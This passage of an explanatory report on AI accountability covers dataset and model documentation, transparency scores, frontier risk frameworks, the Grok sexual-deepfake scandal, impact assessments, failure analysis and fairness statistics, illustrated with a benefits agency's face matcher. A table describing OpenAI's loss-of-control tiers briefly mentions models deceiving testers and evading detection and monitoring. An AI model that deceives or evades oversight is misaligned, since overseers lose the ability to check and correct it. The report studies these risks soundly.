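- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number and the types of data points
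- whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it, and how it cleaned or changed it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data that software has generated.

The law sets no penalty of its own, and the term "high-level" gives developers a lot of discretion. The law would not cover the face matcher, which does not generate content.

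The main objection to laws like this is that they force companies to give away trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from which data a company bought and how the company filtered it. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet may reveal proprietary information by accident. Mitchell and colleagues would let a developer with confidential data publish just the basic mix of groups and any other details that point to likely biases.

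Companies could also give the full details to a regulator in confidence and a shorter version to everyone else, as happens in the EU. IBM's example suggests that companies could publish more than they do. It earned every available point on training data in the 2025 index and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. But IBM sells to businesses that want this information, so its example doesn't prove that a company competing to build the most capable model could publish as much without losing anything.

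Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from revealing what they trained on. Fear of being sued is a weaker argument against disclosure than a real trade secret, because copyright owners are among the people the summaries are for.

### System cards and safety reports

Frontier developers publish system cards, which describe a model and the safeguards around it. The cards mostly report test results, such as how well the model writes software, whether it helps with dangerous requests and how it behaves under attack. Some include a paragraph or two about training data.

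In the Safety and Security Model Report, a company has to explain why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The report comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that have signed the code's safety chapter send the report to the EU's AI Office when they release one of the most capable models.

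OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one company prepares that argument. OpenAI compares test results with three tiers of risk. For cyberattacks, these range from a model that gives about as much help as publicly available resources to one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company then records why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions might undermine its reasons. Better tools could be one such condition, since OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

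A dataset record can't replace a report of the model's test results, because nobody can tell from a list of websites whether a model trained on them could plan a cyberattack. But test results are hard to interpret without a record of the data. If the test questions were in the training data, a model may score well from memory. If the developer trained it to refuse the exact requests used in a safety test, it may look safer than it is. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far their training and test data overlapped.

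### What developers write in practice

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model or dataset. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then used keywords to detect what each card covered. Far more cards had a section on training (74.3%) than on limitations (17.4%) or evaluation (15.4%). Cards for the 100 most downloaded models did better, but still only 47% covered evaluation and 39% covered limitations.

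A keyword search doesn't measure the quality of a section. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared documentation with the questions in Mitchell and colleagues' proposal and found that the answers were often vague. It also found no sign that the most popular models on Hugging Face had more comprehensive documentation. The figures may have improved since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards, but its sample was small and its method was different, so the comparison with 2022 is weak.

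Records of datasets have similar gaps. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all the recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators documented uses and motivation best, and collection and processing worst. The entry that should halt the project in the face-matching example was in the collection section.

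The transparency index is the best evidence on the largest developers. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers marked every answer independently. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

The one-third fall in 2025 was partly due to changes in the indicators and the mix of companies. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some became stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that submitted reports tended to score higher. The earlier rise was also partly due to a change of method, since 2024 was the first year companies sent in reports. Some companies did disclose less in 2025, including AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, which stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it had used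 for training.

Companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions, so this finding is firmer than the trend. In 2025 they averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on its basic properties, such as size and languages. Eight of the 13 scored zero on those properties.

### Forms filled in after the decision

Another objection is that staff fill in the forms once the launch is settled, so the answers change nothing. The faces dataset shows part of the problem. Gebru and colleagues wrote its datasheet more than ten years after the dataset's release, and had to answer "Unknown" to the question of whether anyone had reviewed the project's ethics. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to accompany models that had already passed a careful review. If the provider writes the card only after that review, the reviewers have to decide without it.

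Late documentation can still be useful. A datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books, revealed copyright problems and duplicates after developers had already trained early language models on the collection, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, and to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. They also oppose automating the process, because the creators are supposed to think about what they are doing and change it if necessary. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) instead has a language model write the model card. Software can reliably count photographs or report a file's format, but it can't determine that customers agreed only to printing unless someone has already written that down.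 If nobody has, a fluent guess would be worse than leaving the answer blank.

Writing a model card usually takes too little time to justify leaving it until the end. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. A datasheet for a large collection of photographs would take much longer. They also compared the models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but the other 26 did no better than the comparison group. The trial measured only downloads, so it can't show whether the cards prevented any misuse.

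A release gate can control when the documentation is written. The agency could refuse to consider the face matcher until it has a dated datasheet and a draft model card, and could ask the provider what it changed as a result of writing them. If the provider can't name any changes, the reviewer should check the collection records directly.

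## How are foreseeable harms found before release?

The benefits agency learns from the face matcher's datasheet that only 4% of the people in the training photographs are over 60. That points to one group at risk, but the agency still has to find the others. Impact assessments use set questions about the people affected. Engineers use failure mode analysis and system-theoretic analysis to trace how a system could go wrong. Developers of frontier models write catastrophe scenarios and test whether a model could make them possible.

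### What "foreseeable" means

A court deciding a negligence claim asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if not the exact way it happened. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although the explosion was not.

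Safety engineers also plan for misuse. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write safety standards, covers uses that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's similar definition also covers interaction with other systems. The face matcher's provider therefore has to consider a thief who holds a printed photograph up to the camera, even if the terms of use forbid it.

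A rare harm can still be foreseeable. A company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody there thought of the problem, because the test is what a careful company would have thought of. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so an analysis dated before release can protect a developer that did the work properly.

### The Grok image scandal

On 29 December 2025 the social network X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people by typing a request to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users asked it to remove someone's clothes. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to The Independent.

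The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. It found 12,995 sexualised images of men, women or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period would have been sexualised. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

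This misuse was easy to foresee. An app called DeepNude had offered to undress women in photographs in 2019, and X was giving a similar ability to a very large number of people.

X also had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Across the reports, X treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

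No regulator has yet ruled on whether X broke the law. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had dealt with systemic risks before adding Grok, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). UK law requires a platform to reassess the risk of illegal content before any significant change to its service (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026). Ofcom was still gathering evidence on that duty in October, nine months after it opened its case (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

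### The foreseeability test in the EU ban

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, in force since 2 December, has no exemption for systems already on the market, as the law firm Cooley points out. A provider that never intended this use still breaches the ban if three conditions hold:

- The system's design, training or features make the output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Users can get the output without significant technical modification.
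- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European Union's recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also account for foreseeable ways around them. A filter that blocks the word "undress" but lets through an obvious paraphrase would probably be inadequate.

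Grok would probably have met all three conditions in early January, when users got the images by typing ordinary requests. The ban covers fewer kinds of image than the public counts do. For images of adults, it applies only to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would not cover a photograph edited to put a woman in a bikini.

To confirm that its safeguards work, a developer must try to defeat them, which could mean generating illegal images. The recitals therefore allow developers to test safeguards against child sexual abuse material in this way where national law provides a defence. A developer in a country without that defence would have to rely on indirect tests.

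Some details of the EU ban on AI nudification tools are still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

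### Impact assessments

The ban concerns one kind of harm that lawmakers have already identified. Assessors have to find the others through impact assessments. Four widely used forms differ mainly in what happens after the assessor completes them.

| Assessment | Who does it, and when | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, before they put an automated decision system into use | Fixed questions that carry points | The score determines the safeguards |
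| EU data protection impact assessment | Any organisation, before high-risk processing of personal data | Purpose, necessity, risks and safeguards | The organisation must consult the regulator if the risk remains high |
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies, before first use of a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Affected groups, specific harms, human oversight and complaints | The deployer notifies the authority |
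| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including from misuse | The organisation decides |

Canada's form is the most mechanical. It works in four steps:

1. Staff answer questions about the project, the data, the algorithm and the decision. Riskier answers earn more points.
2. The form converts the total into a raw impact score, as a percentage of the maximum.
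3. Staff answer questions about consultation and safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the points available, the form cuts the raw score by 15%.
4. The result determines the level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75%, and IV above that.

The software may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Suppose the face matcher has a raw score of 56%, which puts it at level III. If the agency earns 80% of the safeguard points, the score falls to 47.6% (56 × 0.85), and the system drops to level II. If the agency earns 79%, the score stays at 56%. The agency writes the answers about safeguards itself, and one more favourable answer could remove the requirement for a human decision.

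The EU's data protection assessment, which has no score, requires the organisation to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out its safeguards. To show necessity, the benefits agency must explain why it needs face matching when staff could check documents in person. If a high risk remains, the agency must consult the data protection regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to respond, with a possible six-week extension, and can prohibit the processing.

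In a fundamental-rights assessment, the deployer states which groups the system will affect, how long and how often it will be used, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The 2026 Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. This saves work, but an agency that starts from a form about personal data may overlook people who abandon a claim before the system has processed much data about them.

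ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is voluntary guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects, including those of foreseeable misuse. It sets no pass mark, so two organisations could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

### Failure mode analysis

A questionnaire can identify older claimants as a group at risk but may not show how the system would fail them. Failure mode analysis is a method for working that out. The US military developed it in the 1940s, and car and aircraft makers still use it.

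A team asks how each part of the system could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability. A high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

Here are three failures for the face matcher, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
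|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects a genuine older claimant with a nine-year-old document photograph | Payment waits for a staff check | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| Software accepts an impostor | A thief collects a benefit in the claimant's name | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Software keeps refusing blurred pictures from a cheap phone, and the claimant gives up | An eligible person gets no money | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |

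The cheap phone ranks highest because nobody would notice the problem. The agency's statistics cover only completed comparisons, and this claimant never completes one. The team could count abandoned claims and review them weekly, which might lower the detectability score from 9 to 3 and the product to 120. It could also offer an appointment at the staffed counter after two failed pictures, which would lower the severity too.

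The likelihood scores are guesses until somebody tests the software. The team goes through the causes of each failure and writes a list of what to test:

- claimants over 60, grouped by the age of their document photograph
- people with darker skin, in daylight and in poor indoor light
- people with facial injuries or other changes since the document photograph
- cheap and old phones, including phones with scratched lenses
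- impostors who resemble the claimant, such as siblings, and printed photographs held up to the camera
- people who start a claim and do not finish it.

### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown.

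Suppose the agency keeps its ten severity grades, with the same definitions and order, but numbers them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20. The rejected older claimant still has a severity of 6 and a product of 168. The impostor's severity rises from 9 to 14, which raises the product from 144 to 224 (14 × 2 × 8). The impostor now ranks above the rejected claimant, although the software has not changed.

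Very different failures can also get the same product. A fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, and so does a frequent nuisance with scores of 2, 10 and 2. For this reason, the car industry's 2019 handbook on the method replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight and sorts failures into high, medium and low priority.

Multiplication does make sense for real quantities. If 20 impostors a year each take $5,000, the loss is $100,000 a year. An agency without such figures can still use the scores to start a discussion, but it should deal with every failure rated 9 or 10 for severity, even if its multiplied score is low.

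### Harm without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, such as an eligible person going unpaid, and then draws a diagram of who controls what. At the benefits agency, managers set the match threshold, the software sorts the claims, and staff check the ones it rejects. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could result from omitting it, taking it in the wrong situation, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these harmful cases could happen.

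Raising the match threshold is one such action. With 200,000 claims a year and a 2% rejection rate, staff have to check about 16 rejected claims per working day and can manage 20. After a report on fraud, managers raise the threshold and the number of rejections doubles to 32 a day. The backlog grows by 12 a day and reaches 3,000 after a year of 250 working days. A person rejected then would wait 150 working days for a check.

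The software applied the threshold correctly, the staff worked at the planned speed, and the managers followed the fraud policy, so a list of component failures could easily omit this problem. The remedy is a rule that managers can't raise the threshold until they have enough staff for the extra checks.

The two engineering methods may overlap more in practice than this example suggests. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both to the same car collision-avoidance system and got similar results. *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 30 AI industry practitioners about using the methods. It concludes that both could give structure to analyses of social harms, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace of work.

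### Risk modelling for frontier models

Nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model, so developers start from severe outcomes and work backwards. The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses in a single incident. Its four categories are cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

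OpenAI writes threat scenarios for these risks. In a biological scenario, for example, someone with basic technical training might try to produce a known pathogen. Analysts would ask what stops that person today and whether a model could remove the obstacle. For each of its three capability tiers, the company decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached that tier.

| Tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
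|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Complex tasks below expert level; deception only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Long tasks at expert level; reliable evasion of many detection methods |
| 3 | Help for an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or the full production process without a person | Better than top experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion |

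For the novice in tier 2, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. If the company instead compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI then decides whether to accept the residual risk, considering how large and how probable the harm is, how good the safeguards are, and how much safety margin to leave. If the risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

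The framework gives no figure for an acceptable probability of disaster, so outsiders can't check whether a decision met the company's own standard. Aviation regulators set a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they have decades of data on how aircraft parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. A made-up probability might be worse than an honest judgement, but the company could still publish a range and its reasons.

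OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing the model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a single political message may look harmless until an investigator connects it to a thousand fake accounts. But developers can measure persuasion in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Such a test can show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last, though it can't predict a particular campaign.

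The focus on single catastrophic incidents also leaves out a lot of serious harm. Millions of sexual deepfakes might cause no deaths and no billion-dollar loss, and they don't fit any of the four categories well. A developer that relied on this framework alone could release an image generator like Grok's without analysing its most obvious misuse.

### How good are people at anticipating harm?

Two teams can analyse the same process and find different failures. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two groups of hospital staff separately analysed the use of the same antibiotics, and only 17% of the failures appeared on both lists. A table made by one team, like the one for the face matcher, therefore probably misses many failures, and a second team could be worth the cost.

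Many developers do not look for harms. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists for *"That's Important, but..."* and found that they thought anticipating unintended consequences was important but rarely did it. They had no established process for it, and academia rewarded fast publication.

Software can help people foresee harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool that shows developers news reports of related AI incidents, along with possible harms suggested by a language model. In a study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. For *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers and a language model short descriptions of an AI system misbehaving and asked who might suffer. The two together produced a more diverse set of harms than either did alone. Today's models are far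 stronger and would probably produce longer lists, but someone would still have to find out which harms were real.

Some evidence also supports asking a wider range of people. In *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote scenarios about generative AI in the news, and the groups expected different impacts. A benefits claimant with an old phone might likewise think of the blurred pictures before an engineer with a new one does.

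These studies mostly measured how many harms people listed, how varied the harms were, or how closely the lists agreed. They did not follow systems after release to see which predictions came true. They support bringing in more people and using AI tools to widen the search, but an agency can't use them to estimate what share of the real harms it has found.

### Who decides what counts as a harm?

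The assessor may also leave out a harm on purpose. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that institutions construct the "impacts" they measure, and that these can differ from the harms people experience. The benefits agency could define impact as the average delay in payment. That average would leave out claimants who gave up, because they received no payment.

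Selbst (2021) makes the related argument in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that regulators have to give companies discretion because companies have the technical knowledge, and that companies will tend to use this discretion in ways that suit their business and limit their liability. X's reports fit this description because X chose which services to assess and left out Grok.

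Selbst still supports assessments because, even if one does not change the project, regulators can learn from the records how companies build these systems and write better rules later. Publishing assessments also lets outsiders check them. Because X had to publish its reports, Vergnolle could show that X had left Grok out of them.

Fixed questions like those on Canada's form limit the assessor's discretion only if departments complete the form. A 2024 register by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed 303 uses of AI and automation in the Canadian government. At the time, the government had published 18 assessments. Many of the 303 probably did not need one, because the rule covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Colorado never tested compulsory assessments on private companies because it repealed its law before the requirement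 took effect.

The people who build a system know best how it works, so they have to take part in the analysis, but others can help decide its scope. The benefits agency could let a claimants' organisation add failures to the table before anyone scores them, and require a written reason for each one the team removes.

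## How is a system tested across groups of people?

The benefits agency's harm analysis listed groups of people the face matcher might fail, such as claimants over 60 and people with cheap phones. Testers measure how often it fails each group by running the software on cases with known answers and counting the errors. They then check whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would explain.

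### The rates that testers calculate

| Rate | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate | Genuine pairs rejected ÷ all genuine pairs | The software rejects a claimant's own photograph |
| False match rate | Impostor pairs accepted ÷ all impostor pairs | A thief passes as the claimant |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who should not be flagged | Fraud software flags an honest claimant |
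| False negative rate, or miss rate | People wrongly missed ÷ everyone who should be flagged | Fraud software misses a false claim |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 80 of 100 flagged claims are fraudulent |
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ everyone considered | Hiring software shortlists 30 of 100 applicants |

A group's error rate can be calculated from far fewer people than were tested. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that only people who have a disease count towards a medical test's miss rate. If 1,000 older patients take the test and 20 have the disease, the miss rate for older patients is calculated from those 20 people.

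### A test of the face matcher

Suppose 8,000 claimants under 60 and 400 over 60 each try the face matcher once with their own document. It rejects 80 of the younger claimants (1%) and 12 of the older ones (3%). The overall rejection rate of 1.1% (92 in 8,400) looks good because 95% of the people tested were under 60, but the software wrongly rejected older people three times as often as younger people.

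Another 400 older people would probably have produced a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook formula works badly when errors are rare, so Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend a version of the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p among n people, with z = 1.96, the basic version is:

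[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives 0.8% to 1.2% for the younger group and 1.7% to 5.2% for the older group. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, since a similar calculation for the ratio of the two rates gives a range of 1.6 to 5.5. If the agency's limit were 2% for every group, the test could not show whether the older group met it. The test also doesn't show whether the cause was old document photographs, old phones or the software itself.

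The basic formula assumes that every result is independent. Fogliato and colleagues show that it can give too narrow a range when the same people appear repeatedly, and they adjust it to allow for this. Suppose the 400 attempts came from 100 people who tried four times each, and each person always got the same result. The test would contain only 100 independent results, and the range for the older group would widen to 1.0% to 8.5%, which overlaps with the younger group's range.

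### How many people does each group need?

A system can have a high failure rate even if a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the software accepts all 30 people with facial injuries in a test, its true failure rate for that group could be about 10%.

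By the same rule, the agency would need 150 people with no failures to show that a group's rate is below 2%. But software with a true rate of 1% would fail this test 78% of the time, because at least one of the 150 people would be rejected. A fairer test allows a few failures but needs more people. For an 80% chance of showing that a group with a true rate of 1% is below the 2% limit, the agency needs about 1,300 people from that group.

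If the agency only wants to estimate a rate to within a margin d, it can use a simpler formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a rate of about 3% with a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,100 people. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

These numbers apply to each group, so a large test of the whole population may miss a high failure rate in a small group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a system with a failure limit of 5%. The failure rate was 15% for a group that made up 1% of cases and 2% for everyone else. The system passed a test of 400 random cases 85% of the time, and it nearly always passed a test of 1,600. A random sample of 400 contains about four cases from the small group, and more than half the time none of the four would fail.

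deVadoss calculated that a reliable test of the small group needs 312 of its members, which means 31,200 cases if the tester samples at random. The agency can avoid most of that cost by recruiting members of small groups directly.

### Choosing the groups

Testers should fix their list of groups before they see any results. They also need to consider combinations of traits, because software may work well for women on average and for people with darker skin on average, but badly for women with darker skin.

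The number of groups grows quickly when traits are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, three ranges of skin tone and two kinds of phone make 48 groups. If 2,400 people are spread evenly across them, each group has 50, and a group with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of about 6%.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose the software works equally well for all 48 groups, and testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. They should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is about 91% if the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction divides 5% by 48, so a gap counts only if chance would produce one that large in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons or fewer. This removes most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of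 false alarms among the gaps testers report.

The agency could choose five or six groups in advance and apply its pass mark to those. If it finds a surprising gap in another group, it should repeat the test on new people before drawing a conclusion.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as strong evidence. If software rejects half of all applicants, it will reject everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as evidence in a group of a given size. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120.

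*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends describing such small groups as unresolved and publishing the group sizes, the confidence intervals and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Testers can then collect more data, merge similar groups, or examine how the system makes its decisions. This advice matters because a report of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no gap, that the group was too small to reveal one, or that the testers looked at the wrong trait.

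### When the people tested differ from the users

Suppose the face matcher fails 1% of people with new phones and 6% of people with old ones. If 10% of the people in the test have old phones, the overall failure rate in the test is 1.5%. If 40% of real claimants have them, the rate among claimants will be 3%. The agency can correct for this by giving the results from old phones more weight, but only if it recorded which phone each person used and tested enough old ones.

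Weighting cannot correct every unrepresentative test. For example, data from completed claims leaves out people who gave up before finishing. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that results from such data may be invalid unless testers can justify an assumption about why people are missing.

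A company may also have a reason to describe its users inaccurately. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a deployer told the auditor what mix of cases to expect. When the system's true failure rate was above the limit, exaggerating the share of easy cases raised the average chance that the system would wrongly pass from 0.2% to 45.7%. deVadoss proposes later comparing the declared mix with actual use and charging the deployer for the difference.

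Pfohl and colleagues also recommend comparing people in similar circumstances. If older and younger claimants with the same kind of phone have the same failure rate, the phones probably explain the gap between the age groups, and offering appointments at the staffed counter may help more than retraining the model. The agency should still report the original gap, because older claimants wait longer for their money whatever the cause.

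### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose the agency also uses software that flags claims for a fraud investigation. Fraud occurs in 10% of claims from group A and 20% of claims from group B. For both groups, 80% of the claims the software flags are fraudulent (its precision), and it misses 20% of the fraudulent claims (its miss rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
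| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 200 | 400 |
| All honest claimants | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 5.0% |

An honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group that has committed fraud:

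False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. For group A, p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.111, so the false positive rate is 2.2%. For group B it is 0.25, so the false positive rate is 5%. If the base rates differ, the precision, miss rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the software makes no mistakes.

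In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and a "high-risk" label was about equally reliable for both groups, the error rates had to differ between the groups. Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS could therefore use the same data to support their case.

The agency could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone in group B. That would lower the group's false positive rate but miss more of its fraud, and using different thresholds for different ethnic groups may be illegal. The base rates could also be wrong. If investigators have checked group B more often in the past, the records will contain more of its fraud even if both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

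A system with equal error rates across groups can therefore still be unfair. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups really differ, even the best possible model for each group will usually have different error rates, so unequal rates don't always mean a system was badly built. Better software can still reduce the number of honest people it flags in both groups.

### Who chooses the measure and the pass mark?

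Choosing a measure means deciding which mistakes matter most, which can't be done with statistics. Roy and colleagues suggest starting with the harm each error does. For a hospital sepsis alarm, they prioritize the miss rate because delayed treatment can kill. For software that predicts death in intensive care, a false positive can also do serious harm by prompting doctors to discuss end-of-life care too early.

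The developer of the benefits agency's system can explain what error rates are achievable, but it shouldn't choose the measure alone, because it has a reason to prefer one that its product passes. The agency should choose, after hearing from claimants, and publish its reasons before the test. The agency also has an interest in the result, since it saves money by catching fraud, while the people it wrongly investigates bear the harm. For high-risk uses, a regulator could set minimum requirements. deVadoss would also have the regulator set the list of groups and make the deployer pay for testing each one.

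A pass mark should usually combine a maximum error rate for every group with a limit on the gap between groups. A ratio of error rates can mislead on its own, because rates of 0.01% and 0.03% have the same ratio as 1% and 3% but affect far fewer people. A developer could also improve the ratio by making the software worse for the better-served group.

The best-known pass mark is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's (42 ÷ 60), which is below the limit.

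The rule is easy to apply but only a rule of thumb. With ten applicants in each group, selecting five from one and three from the other gives a ratio of 60%, which could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 84%, which passes, although the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The original guidelines allow for both problems by considering statistical significance and sample size.

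The four-fifths rule is a poor test for the face matcher. If the software accepts 99% of one group and 89% of another, the ratio is about 90%, which passes easily even though the second group's failure rate is 11 times as high. The rule also doesn't measure whether each decision was correct, so an employer could pass it by selecting unqualified people from one group and qualified people from another.

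### Testing language models

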